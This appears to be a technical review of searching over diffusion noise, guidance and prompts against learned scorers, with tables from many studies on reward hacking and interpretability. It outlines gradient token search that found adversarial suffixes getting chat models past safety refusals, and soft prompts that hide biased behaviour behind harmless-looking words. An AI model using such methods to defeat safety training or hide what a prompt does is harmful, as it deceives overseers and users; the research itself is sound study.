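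The sampler doesn't reach even this sharper distribution when $s$ differs from 1. The classifier's probability for a noisy picture is an average over the clean pictures it might have come from. To reach the sharper distribution, guidance would have to raise the probability for each clean picture to the power $s$ and then average, but it averages first. If the target class is "cat" and a noisy picture is equally likely to have come from a clear picture of a cat or of a dog, the correct factor for $s=2$ is $(1^2+0^2)/2=0.5$, but guidance uses $0.5^2=0.25$. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) note in *NatADiff* that guided sampling therefore loses its theoretical guarantee, although it often produces better-looking pictures.

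### The complaint that guidance attacks the evaluator

Researchers often measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from a classifier called Inception. A lower FID is better. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans pointed out that repeatedly following a different classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on Inception. Guidance could therefore lower FID without improving the images.

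Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, uses no separate classifier. One network predicts the noise both with the label, $\epsilon(x_t,y)$, and without it, $\epsilon(x_t)$, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

With $\omega=1$, the sampler uses the prediction with the label, and a larger $\omega$ makes it extrapolate. If the network predicts 0.2 for one number without the label and 0.5 with it, then $\omega=3$ gives 1.1, which is beyond both predictions. Developers routinely use values of this size, so even ordinary image generation departs from the distribution the model learned. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets acts as the gradient of a classifier implicit in the generator. The method therefore removes the external classifier that the pictures might fool, but the problem with powers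 other than 1 remains.

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) kept the external classifier and tried to make its gradients more reliable. They present a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its training loss or accuracy, so ordinary training does not ensure that the gradients are useful for guidance. They used adversarial training to address this. For each noisy training image, they searched for a small change that would fool the classifier, stopped as soon as they found one, and trained the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

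They then generated 50,000 pictures from 1,000 classes with each method. Precision estimates the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall estimates how much of the variety in real pictures the model covers.

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

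The robust classifier's advantage in FID is small, and FID itself is in doubt, so a survey gives better evidence. People compared 200 pairs of pictures and gave 5,018 answers. The two pictures in each pair were made from the same random seed. People preferred the robust classifier's picture in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and saw no difference in the rest, so better gradients produced somewhat better pictures. The robust classifier also worked best at $s=1$, the value that follows from Bayes' rule, while the ordinary one worked best at 0.5. But the survey didn't include unguided pictures, so we can't tell from it how much of the large fall in FID, from 5.91 to 2.97, reflected better pictures.

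Kawar and colleagues point out that a classifier can bring in information from outside the generator, which classifier-free guidance can't do. A preference model also supplies outside information, so a developer who wants higher preference scores has to return to using an external scorer.

### Natural-looking pictures that fool classifiers

If the guiding classifier isn't robust, the sampler often produces a coherent picture of the wrong thing, which the classifier still labels as the target class. Collins and colleagues suggest this happens because the diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural ones while the classifier pushes it towards the target class. In their account, the nearest picture that satisfies both is often a natural one with an almost invisible adversarial change.

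Their own method produces such errors on purpose. To make a picture of a burger that classifiers call a banana, it combines guidance towards "burger", weaker guidance towards a prompt that names both objects, and a classifier's gradient. It averages the classifier's predictions over several altered versions of the picture, such as crops and rotations. This reduces the effect of invisible changes and favours visible banana features.

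In one test, the researchers used the gradients of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and chose target classes similar to the true ones. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.3% of the resulting pictures, and eight other classifiers misclassified 64% on average. With plain classifier guidance, the figures were 99.9% and 39%. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the prompt asks for features of both objects and a classifier can name only one. The researchers acknowledge that image defects inflated the success rate in one setting, where targets were chosen randomly.

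*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can fool a classifier without access to its gradients. The method converts a photograph back into a partly noisy state, then denoises it over five steps while testing small changes against the classifier's output probabilities. It can change the latent (the intermediate picture in the model's compressed form), the embedding of the text prompt, or both. The table shows how often two classifiers still recognized the photographs after the attack.

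| What the search changed | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding only | 67.9% | 76.7% |
| Latent only | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Both | 13.9% | 18.7% |

Searching the prompt embedding was much weaker than searching the latent, perhaps partly because the method kept the embedding within a small distance of the original and changed it only during the last quarter of denoising. Within those limits, the embedding search barely affected image quality, with an FID of 58.3 compared with 59.9 for the latent search.

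In both studies, keeping a picture natural-looking did not make the classifier's answer correct, so these are mainly scorer failures.

### Direct noise optimization

Guidance has to judge a picture before it is finished. When Tang and colleagues tried guidance with the gradient of an aesthetic score, a network trained on human ratings, it failed to raise the score at all (5.22 to 5.34, compared with 5.37 without guidance). Their alternative runs the whole sampling process, scores the finished picture and then adjusts the noise it started from. If $M(z)$ is the picture that the frozen model makes from noise $z$, the search solves

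$$\max_z\; r(M(z))$$

by following the gradient of the score $r$ back through every sampling step. It starts from ordinary random noise. The sampler that Tang and colleagues chose adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, and they optimize all of it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model whose starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, that makes more than 800,000 adjustable numbers for one picture.

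They prove that, under a smoothness condition, small enough steps never lower the average score. The proof covers only the score, so it doesn't guarantee that outputs stay within the range the model normally produces. Two experiments used a toy model that generates points instead of pictures, spread evenly over a ring between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre. In the first, the reward had many peaks, and 100 steps of optimization moved the points towards them. In the second, the reward was highest at (1.4, 1.4), which is outside the ring, about 2 units from the centre. A search confined to the ring would stop at its best point, about (0.85, 0.85), but after 1,000 steps every point had left the ring.

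Researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness, measured as the average value of all pixels. The duck had turned bluish after about 20 steps and white after 50. Brightness increased as intended, but the image no longer matched the prompt.

### Why improbable noise breaks the generator

Tang and colleagues trace this to noise that the model would never receive in ordinary use. A diffusion model trains on vectors of Gaussian noise. The squared length of such a vector is the sum of the squares of its numbers, and each square averages 1. A vector of 16,384 numbers therefore has a length close to $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$, almost always between 125 and 131.

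The vector of all zeros has the highest probability density, but random draws virtually never land near it. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the region near zero has almost no volume compared with the shell at distance 128. A limit on density alone would therefore allow noise unlike any the model was trained on. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion all zeros as its noise, the image contained nothing recognizable.

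Checking the vector's length isn't enough either. The researchers also made a vector by drawing a quarter of its numbers at random and repeating them to fill the rest. It had about the right length but also produced a poor picture.

They therefore test whether the numbers behave like independent draws. The test cuts the noise into $m$ pieces of $k$ numbers each, usually pairs, and checks two things: whether the average piece is close to zero, and whether the numbers have the right spread and no correlation within pieces. Standard inequalities limit how often real noise would fail each check. If the average piece has length $M$, for example, the limit is

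$$p_1=2e^{-mM^2/2k}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With 8,192 pairs, an average of length 0.05 gives about 1%, and one of length 0.1 gives about three in a billion. The spread and correlation check gives a second limit, $p_2$. The search then maximizes

$$r(M(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(\Pi z)+\log p_2(\Pi z)\big]$$

where $\Pi$ is a random reordering of the numbers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Reordering makes the test more reliable because Gaussian noise remains Gaussian noise in any order.

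The researchers tested the penalty on prompts that contradicted the reward, such as a black animal with a reward for brightness or a white one with a reward for darkness. The penalty slowed the search slightly, but the pictures matched their prompts much better throughout the search, according to two models that score how well a picture fits a text. Among example pictures of nearly equal brightness, those made without the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour.

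### Results on learned preference scores

The penalty mattered less for three scores learned from human judgements: the aesthetic score, PickScore and a similar model called HPSv2. The noise became improbable more slowly, perhaps because some broken pictures score low on these three but not on brightness. When the researchers optimized the aesthetic score, the other two scores fell only if the penalty was left out.

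In a few minutes per picture, the search raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 8.59, close to the 8.94 that another group had reached by training the generator's weights. Best-of-n reached only 6.53 in ten minutes. The search also raised PickScore from 21.1 to 25.1, compared with 22.1 for best-of-n.

The pictures may have improved less than these numbers suggest. Tang and colleagues' penalty addresses generator failures but not ordinary-looking pictures that the scorer overrates. The other two preference models are a useful check, but they can share errors with the model whose score the search optimized.

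When a scorer returns a number but no gradient, a search can estimate the gradient by making small random changes and recording how the score changes. For the aesthetic score, changing the pixels worked poorly because it produced speckled pictures unlike those the scorer was trained on. Changing the noise and then running the full generator worked much better. Here, the generator kept the pictures similar to the scorer's training data, as long as the noise stayed close to ordinary.

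### The case for constraining the picture

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that a penalty on noise can't prevent reward hacking, because noise vectors that are close together can produce very different pictures. Their proof uses a much simpler process than a real generator, in which each step multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After many steps, two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ lead to output distributions whose KL divergence is about

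$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

With $\sigma=1$ and a difference of 0.1, the divergence is 0.001 nats for $\theta=1.1$ and 0.5 nats for $\theta=10$, so no single rule converts a distance in noise into a distance between outputs for every generator. But $\theta$ is fixed for any one generator, and its outputs still become more alike as the starting values do.

The argument also doesn't account for Tang and colleagues' penalty, which keeps the noise typical rather than near its starting point. Two independent draws of typical noise are about 181 units apart, so noise can move far from where it started and still be typical.

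A stronger objection is that the penalty depends only on which numbers occur in the noise, not on where they are, because it averages over random reorderings. If ordinary noise were sorted so that the largest numbers were at the top of the picture and the smallest at the bottom, the penalty would not change, even though a random draw would virtually never look like this. An optimizer can therefore leave the training distribution by rearranging numbers, without increasing the penalty.

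Zhai and colleagues instead penalize the KL divergence between the pictures that the model makes from the optimized noise and those it makes from the original noise. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they replace it with

$$\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\lVert s(x_t\mid z_0)\rVert^2-\lVert s(x_t\mid z)\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at step $t$, and $s$ is the model's estimate of $\nabla\log p(x_t)$. This is a rough substitute. It compares only the sizes of the estimates, so two different pictures can have a difference of zero, and it can become negative, which a KL divergence can't. The researchers leave an analysis of its accuracy to future work.

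Even so, it limited how far the optimized pictures drifted from the generator's ordinary ones. The researchers used a separate measure of the distance between sets of pictures to compare those optimized for the aesthetic score with 900 ordinary ones from the same generator. The distance was 0.281 for direct noise optimization, which included Tang and colleagues' penalty, and 0.063 for MIRA. The next table covers 45 prompts that each name an animal. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, preferred the optimized picture to the original generator's.

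| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| Direct noise optimization | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

Direct noise optimization is the clearest example so far of an input search that exploits a score learned from people. The score rose by 3.7 points, but the judge preferred the result only 42% of the time. For the prompt "fly", the high-scoring picture didn't show a fly. The test used 45 prompts, too few to show reliably that the pictures became worse on average, but the judge's preferences don't show the improvement that the score suggests.

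In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to those from direct noise optimization in 80.3% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. On a larger generator, SDXL, with HPSv2 as the score, the figure fell to 55.75%. On a fast version of SDXL, people preferred MIRA's images to those from ReNO, another noise search method, in 63.35% of comparisons.

It is less clear how much credit the constraint on pictures deserves. MIRA raised the aesthetic score only about 8% as much as direct noise optimization did, and less than half as much as choosing the best of 50 ordinary pictures. People may therefore have preferred pictures that had hardly changed to pictures that had changed too much. The researchers note that stopping a search early also gives a better match to the prompt and a lower score. A fairer test would stop direct noise optimization when it reached MIRA's score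 and then ask people to compare the pictures. GPT-4o's instructions also favoured MIRA somewhat, because they asked it to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and monochrome pictures, which are typical results of overoptimization.

MIRA's constraint looks more useful for simple rewards. MIRA achieved 87% of direct noise optimization's gain in brightness and 84% of its gain in darkness. In one darkness test with a prompt for a white cat, direct noise optimization produced an almost completely black picture, while MIRA kept the cat.

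### Coarse and fine patterns in the noise

The position of the numbers matters because some patterns in the noise affect the picture far more than others. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) added changes of equal size but different spatial frequency to the starting noise. Low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the picture, altered its structure, while high-frequency changes, which vary from one point to the next, had almost no visible effect. Measurements on SDXL over 100 prompts fitted a power law, with the effect falling as frequency rose.

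Their search therefore changes only the coarse pattern and leaves the fine pattern unchanged. This cuts the number of values to search by a factor of 256, so 16,384 values would become 64. The search uses the cross-entropy method, as many of the planners did. With 200 scored pictures per search, it reached an aesthetic score of 6.49 on SDXL, compared with 5.96 when searching all frequencies and 5.84 when searching only the high ones.

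Ye and colleagues say that gradient methods such as direct noise optimization often raise scores through high-frequency patterns that people can barely see, which causes visual defects and ruins textures. This is compatible with their finding that high-frequency noise has little effect, because a gradient can find the rare pattern to which a scorer is very sensitive, even if a typical pattern does nothing. Tang and colleagues also optimize the noise added late in sampling, which can affect fine detail directly, whereas the frequency measurements cover only the starting noise.

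Blocking fine patterns can't prevent every exploit. A picture's overall brightness is its lowest frequency, so a search restricted to coarse patterns could still turn the black duck white. The study's main comparison doesn't test for this, since it includes only the score that each search was optimizing.

The results also add to the concern about reordering. The coarse arrangement of the noise influences the picture most, but a penalty that ignores position can detect little of that arrangement beyond a change in the overall average. Suppose a search pushes half of the 64 coarse values up to 2 and the other half down to −2. The noise would then have a length of about 128.7 and an unchanged average, and would probably pass Tang and colleagues' test. Yet the chance that 64 random values would all be at least that far from zero is about one in $10^{86}$.

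### Constraining a distribution of noise

Input constraints have a stronger form, which limits how often each kind of noise occurs and doesn't judge vectors one at a time. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a small network to do the work of a noise search in one step. It takes random noise $z$, adds a correction $f(z)$ and passes the result to a frozen generator $g$ that needs only one or a few steps. Training minimizes

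$$\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2-r\big(g(z+f(z))\big)$$

averaged over random noise. The first term stands in for the KL divergence between the corrected noise and ordinary noise. If the network adds the same correction to every vector, the two are exactly equal, so a correction of length 2 costs 2 nats. If the correction varies, the formula leaves out the extra divergence that arises when the network bunches many noise vectors together.

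The researchers show that the ideal noise distribution is ordinary noise reweighted by $e^{r(g(z))}$, where $g(z)$ is the picture generated from noise $z$ and $r$ is the reward. Pictures generated from this reweighted noise follow exactly the distribution that KL-penalized training of the weights is meant to produce. In tests on three fast generators, the method recovered a substantial part of the gains from a separate search for each picture, using a fraction of the compute.

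This approach avoids MIRA's objection because it compares distributions rather than individual vectors. A frozen generator makes a picture exactly as often as it receives noise that leads to it, so if no set of noise vectors becomes more than twice as likely, no set of pictures can either. Similarly, KL divergence can't increase when the same generator processes both distributions, so a true limit on the KL divergence of the noise also applies to the pictures.

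Testing whether individual noise vectors are typical gives no such guarantee. Suppose the generator produces a white duck for the prompt "black duck" once in 10,000 tries, from typical noise. A search that always finds such noise passes any test of typicality, but it makes white ducks 10,000 times as common. This changes the distributions of both the noise and the pictures by at least $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2$ nats.

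Developers therefore don't have to constrain the pictures separately, as long as they constrain the whole distribution of noise and measure its divergence accurately. But many noise vectors can lead to nearly the same picture, so a limit on noise can forbid changes that nobody would see. Constraining the pictures directly would allow those changes, although MIRA's formula is too rough to do this reliably.

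Neither kind of constraint corrects the scorer's errors. If a generator often draws burgers that a classifier mistakes for bananas, a search for bananas can return those burgers while staying well within both limits.

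## Soft prompts and token strings that work without readable meaning

A search over prompts can produce vectors that match no words, or strings of real tokens that nobody would write. Either can work better than a clear instruction, even though people expect prompts, unlike noise vectors, to mean something.

### How a soft prompt moves away from words

To train a soft prompt, a developer runs the frozen model on examples with correct answers and uses gradient descent to adjust only the prompt's vectors so that those answers become more likely. Lester and colleagues did this for 30,000 steps, usually with 100 vectors. On a set of eight language tasks, their largest model did as well with soft prompts as it did when all 11 billion of its weights were trained.

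This procedure doesn't reward a vector for staying near a word. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest two reasons why the result is hard to read. Word embeddings are isolated points in a high-dimensional space, so a tuned vector probably lies far from all of them. The model also received only those points during training, so it may respond irregularly to vectors between them. Replacing each tuned vector with the nearest token produces gibberish and removes the performance gain. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues also found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the space from natural language.

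The vectors still have some relation to words. Lester and colleagues found that a vector's five nearest tokens were usually similar in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", which was not true of random vectors. But they measured nearness by angle, which ignores length, so a vector can count as near a word even if it is far away. The nearest words made little sense when read in order.

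### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the nearest words reveal what a soft prompt does. They picked a text $t$ that had nothing to do with the task, then trained a soft prompt $p$ of $L$ vectors to minimize

$$\text{task loss}(p)+\frac{\gamma}{L}\,\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2$$

where $E(t)$ contains the word embeddings of the text and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search stays near them. To read the result, they replaced each vector with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it.

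They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The frozen model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. The table compares these soft prompts with unconstrained ones of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained to a text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
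| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Constraining a soft prompt's vectors to read as a chosen text reduced accuracy by between 0.6% and 2.3% of its original value. When the overlap with the chosen text was 94% or more, usually at most one word differed. One soft prompt read exactly as a line of computer code but sorted film reviews into five ratings about as well as an unconstrained prompt. Constraining the vectors to a correct description of the task worked no better than constraining them to irrelevant text.

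Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and a deep network can respond very differently to them. Consistent with this, the performance drop on two-rating reviews shrank from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest. Four-token texts were harder to match, with an overlap below 60%.

The researchers searched for these misleading prompts deliberately, so the results don't measure how often ordinary training produces them. But they do show that someone could hide what a prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt and shows customers the harmless words nearest to its vectors, while the vectors bias the ranking against a minority.

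### Asking the model what a soft prompt means

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the frozen model itself to describe a soft prompt. Their method, InSPEcT, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and copy its internal activations at one layer.
2. Write a text that describes several other tasks and ends with placeholder tokens.
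3. Run the model on that text, but overwrite the placeholders' activations with the copied ones.
4. Let the model continue the text, which should produce a description of the soft prompt's task.

They tried this with two chat models of 7 and 8 billion weights, using 12 soft prompts per task. They scored each description by its word overlap with reference descriptions and by the share of the task's class labels it named. The best descriptions had overlap scores of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 and named every label. Descriptions were often uninformative early in training and improved as the soft prompt's accuracy rose. They left one of the five tasks out of the results because its accuracy and descriptions were both poor.

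A variant of the method can reveal shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which some words are misleadingly common in one class. When they asked which features the soft prompt used, those words appeared in the answers more often as training went on. Predictions also tended to favour the associated class when the answers contained those words, but showed no such bias on average when they didn't. The same approach might expose a soft prompt that exploits a preference model, but Ramati and colleagues didn't test this, and their evidence is correlational.

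A soft prompt's position in the text also matters. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an undated web article, reports on some soft prompts trained to fill a gap in a sentence, such as the words after a verb in a command. When a soft prompt that made a model answer in Spanish was trained in the usual position, in front of the text, it led to descriptions written in Spanish. When it was trained inside a sentence, it led to "Speak in Spanish."

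### Searching over tokens with gradients

A search can avoid unfamiliar vectors by using only real tokens, but tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't change them in small steps. Researchers therefore write each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with the chosen token's entry set to 1 and the rest to 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for every entry, including the entries for tokens that aren't in the prompt.

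If $g_a$ is the gradient for the current token and $g_b$ the gradient for a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the swap on the loss is

$$\Delta\text{loss}\approx g_b-g_a$$

For example, if $g_a=0.5$ and $g_b=-1.5$, the estimated loss falls by 2. For a 10-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, a single backward pass gives estimates for all 500,000 swaps. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly, but a swap is a large jump, so the search uses the estimates only to shortlist replacements. It then tests a sample of the shortlist by running the model, keeps the best replacement and repeats.

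Such a search probably won't find the best prompt. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used it to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a 2-billion-weight model. Shortlisted swaps with better estimates were hardly more likely to help, though they were more likely to produce the largest improvements. Separate runs from the same starting prompt also ended at quite different scores. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no exploit exists.

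The method started with attacks on classifiers. In 2018, Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-hot gradients to find the token changes that most increased a classifier's error. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues found universal triggers, short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text accompanies them. AutoPrompt, which Taylor Shin and colleagues published in 2020, searched instead for tokens that made correct labels more likely. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the search to find suffixes that made chat models comply with requests their safety training had taught them to refuse. Some of these suffixes also worked on other models.

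*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) separates a string's transfer to a new request on the same model from its transfer to a different model, since a string could do one without the other. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed harmless machine-made prompts for six language models and found that the last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output. Some other tokens did nothing and were probably there only because the search fixed the prompt's length. Human experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens afterwards. Some changes to these prompts had similar effects when made to natural text, so the prompts may work through ordinary language processing that different models share, which could explain why transfer is possible.

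### RLPrompt

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches over tokens without gradients from the model being prompted. It adds a small trainable layer to a frozen language model, and the combined model writes prompts of two or five tokens. A second frozen model uses each prompt on a task, and reinforcement learning adjusts the small layer to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

On seven classification tasks with 16 training examples per class, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people, 69.2% for soft prompts, and 69.5% for training all the weights. Many of the best prompts were ungrammatical strings of unrelated words and symbols.

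Learned prompts often worked on other models too. Two-token prompts learned on RoBERTa-base, a mid-sized model, classified film reviews with an average accuracy of 88.2% on that model, 89.9% on a larger RoBERTa and 87.8% on GPT-2 Large, which has a different design. On a smaller RoBERTa, they reached only 71.3%. Deng and colleagues found that prompts generally transferred better from small models to large ones than from large to small. An exploit found with little compute on a small open model might therefore work on a larger one, although these prompts weren't exploits.

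Soft prompts don't transfer between models, because each model has its own embedding space. In one test in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), a soft prompt reached 93.4% accuracy on the model used for the search, compared with 88.1% for a token prompt. The token prompt also worked on four other models, where it scored between 61% and 78%.

### When the objective is a preference score

The gradient method works well when the target text is fixed, because the probability of that text changes smoothly with the prompt's vectors. A preference score depends on text sampled from the model, and sampling interrupts the gradient. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning, as RLPrompt does, or first choose a text whose preference score is too high, then search for a prompt that produces it.

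Deng and colleagues expected prompt search to exploit badly designed rewards. They warn that if the reward is the probability of the correct label, the search may find prompts that make one label very likely for every input. They therefore gave a much larger reward whenever the model classified an example correctly.

Their rewriting experiment comes closest to a direct test with learned scorers. A frozen GPT-2 model rewrote negative restaurant and business reviews as positive ones, and vice versa. The reward was the sum of two scores from trained models, one for preserving the content and one for matching the new sentiment. For every method, the researchers sampled 32 rewrites and kept the one with the highest reward. They then asked people to rate 100 outputs per method from 1 to 5.

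| Measure | Prompts written by people | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Content, automatic score (rewarded) | 64.2 | 72.1 |
| Sentiment, automatic score (rewarded) | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Fluency, automatic score (not rewarded) | 93.2 | 89.5 |
| Content, human rating | 4.25 | 4.41 |
| Sentiment, human rating | 4.38 | 4.68 |
| Fluency, human rating | 4.86 | 4.80 |

Human ratings rose on both qualities that the reward covered and barely fell on the one it left out, so the gibberish prompts produced real improvements with no sign of reward hacking. But this was a weak test, because the prompts had only five tokens and each scorer measured one narrow quality.

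Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, searched for prompts that lead to low-reward outputs. They chose 10 requests and a bad response to each, then ran the gradient-guided search for 250 steps to find a 10-token suffix that made the bad response more likely. They sampled 1,000 responses with each suffix and counted the attack as successful if a reward model scored any of them below a threshold for egregiously bad text. The search itself did not use the reward model.

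This criterion is loose, since even an output with a one-in-1,000 chance would meet it more often than not. Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to test a training method that deliberately samples low-reward outputs and makes them less likely. The method appeared to reduce the attacks' success rate, but 10 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

The experiment also doesn't test for reward hacking, because the bad outputs it counted had low scores. The results suggest that strange suffixes can bring out rare behaviour in a frozen model, but they don't show whether a search for high scores would find errors in the scorer.

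Other methods use several scores or limit the outputs. *MORL-Prompt* (2024) optimizes prompts against several rewards and looks for alternatives to summing them, because a prompt can raise the sum by improving one quality at the expense of another. A survey, *RLHF* (2025), describes Align-Pro, which trains a small prompt rewriter to raise the reward while limiting the KL divergence of the frozen model's outputs from a reference model. The basic input search lacks this penalty. The penalty applies to the outputs, not the prompt, so the prompt can still be strange.

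None of these experiments optimized a prompt against a general preference model and then asked people whether the answers had become worse. *Reward hacking through unreadable prompts is therefore plausible, but these studies haven't demonstrated it.*

### What fluency penalties cost

To get readable prompts, researchers often add a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable. They usually measure this by perplexity, which for a prompt of $n$ tokens is

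$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(q_i\mid q_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 80 means the language model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens each time. RLPrompt's optimized prompts for rewriting had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2. That is several times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the model assigned these prompts a lower probability than if it had treated every token as equally likely.

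The cost of making prompts more fluent varies widely between studies:

| Study | Measure | Without fluency limit | With fluency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard Prompts Made Easy* | Classification accuracy | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Patel and colleagues, 5 tokens | Accuracy on film reviews | 81% | 71% |
| Patel and colleagues, 15 tokens | Accuracy on film reviews | 78% | 69% |
| Deng and colleagues | Content preserved in rewriting | 72.1 | 52.4 |

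The light penalty in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* slightly improved accuracy on the four other models. Deng and colleagues used a stricter method, limiting which tokens the prompt writer could choose. This lowered perplexity to 82, but the prompts then preserved content less well than those written by people.

Patel and colleagues call the conflict between interpretability and performance fundamental, but their results suggest that part of the problem lies in measuring interpretability by perplexity, a proxy that a prompt search can exploit. With 15 tokens, the penalized prompt consisted of three common words repeated several times, which had low perplexity but no explanatory value. When they rewarded low perplexity alone, the prompt again repeated words and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance for two classes. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives a similar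 example, in which a repetitive continuation had one of the lowest perplexities.

Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author, judge how clearly prompts showed what an internal feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to the standard token search lowered the feature's activation without making the prompts clearer. Prompts with higher activation were usually clearer, even though they were gibberish, because they contained the words the feature responds to.

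Some of the cost comes from weak searches. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, looked for questions $q$ that would lead a model to a given answer $a$. Maximizing $P(a\mid q)$ alone gave unreadable strings, so they applied Bayes' rule:

$$P(q\mid a)\;\propto\;P(q)\,P(a\mid q)$$

The prior $P(q)$ favours questions to which the language model assigns high probability. This is exponential weighting applied to prompts, with $\log P(a\mid q)$ as the reward. Even with the prior, the gradient-guided search produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. It did much better when it started from a fluent question written by a model trained to generate questions from answers.

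Their own method samples from the formula instead of maximizing it. It replaces, inserts or deletes tokens and accepts or rejects each change at random, with a probability that depends on the formula. A language model judged the method's questions the most plausible for 329 of 371 answers, but it had been instructed to consider non-English characters, which are common in gibberish. The sampled questions made the correct answers slightly less probable than the real questions did.

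Other searches also found fluent prompts with little loss of effectiveness. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports prompts with much lower perplexity than those from a version of AutoPrompt, and comparable accuracy. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), where language models write the prompts, both fluency and success at producing the target behaviour fell in the second round of training and then rose together. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between fluency and effectiveness. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) notes that the best strength for the fluency penalty varies with the target, so its search keeps several prompts at once, each with a different strength.

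### Whether a fluent prompt is a safe one

A fluent prompt's meaning can still have little to do with its effect. One of Deng and colleagues' fluent prompts for making reviews positive was a statement about loving one's life, and it didn't mention rewriting anything. For the answer "Roger Federer", the real question in Nando Tezoh and colleagues' data was about Wimbledon titles, but a sampled question was about a player award in 2018.

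A prompt can also be an exploit even when its wording accurately describes its effect. For example, an instruction to repeat the question is an exploit if the preference model overrates repetition. Fluency penalties can only help with failures that require unfamiliar text.

The strangeness of a prompt and the strangeness of its output are therefore separate matters, as these examples show:

| | Ordinary output | Strange or broken output |
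|---|---|---|
| **Readable prompt** | A normal question and answer | A plain request to leave out all punctuation, which the model follows |
| **Unreadable prompt** | Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts, whose outputs people rated 4.80 out of 5 for fluency | Some of Lester and colleagues' soft prompts, with which models copied parts of the question or returned nothing |

The broken outputs in the last cell came from models trained only to fill gaps in text. They scored zero on the task, so optimizing for the task score would not favor them. A preference model could score such outputs less reliably, because its training data might not include comparisons between them and good ones.

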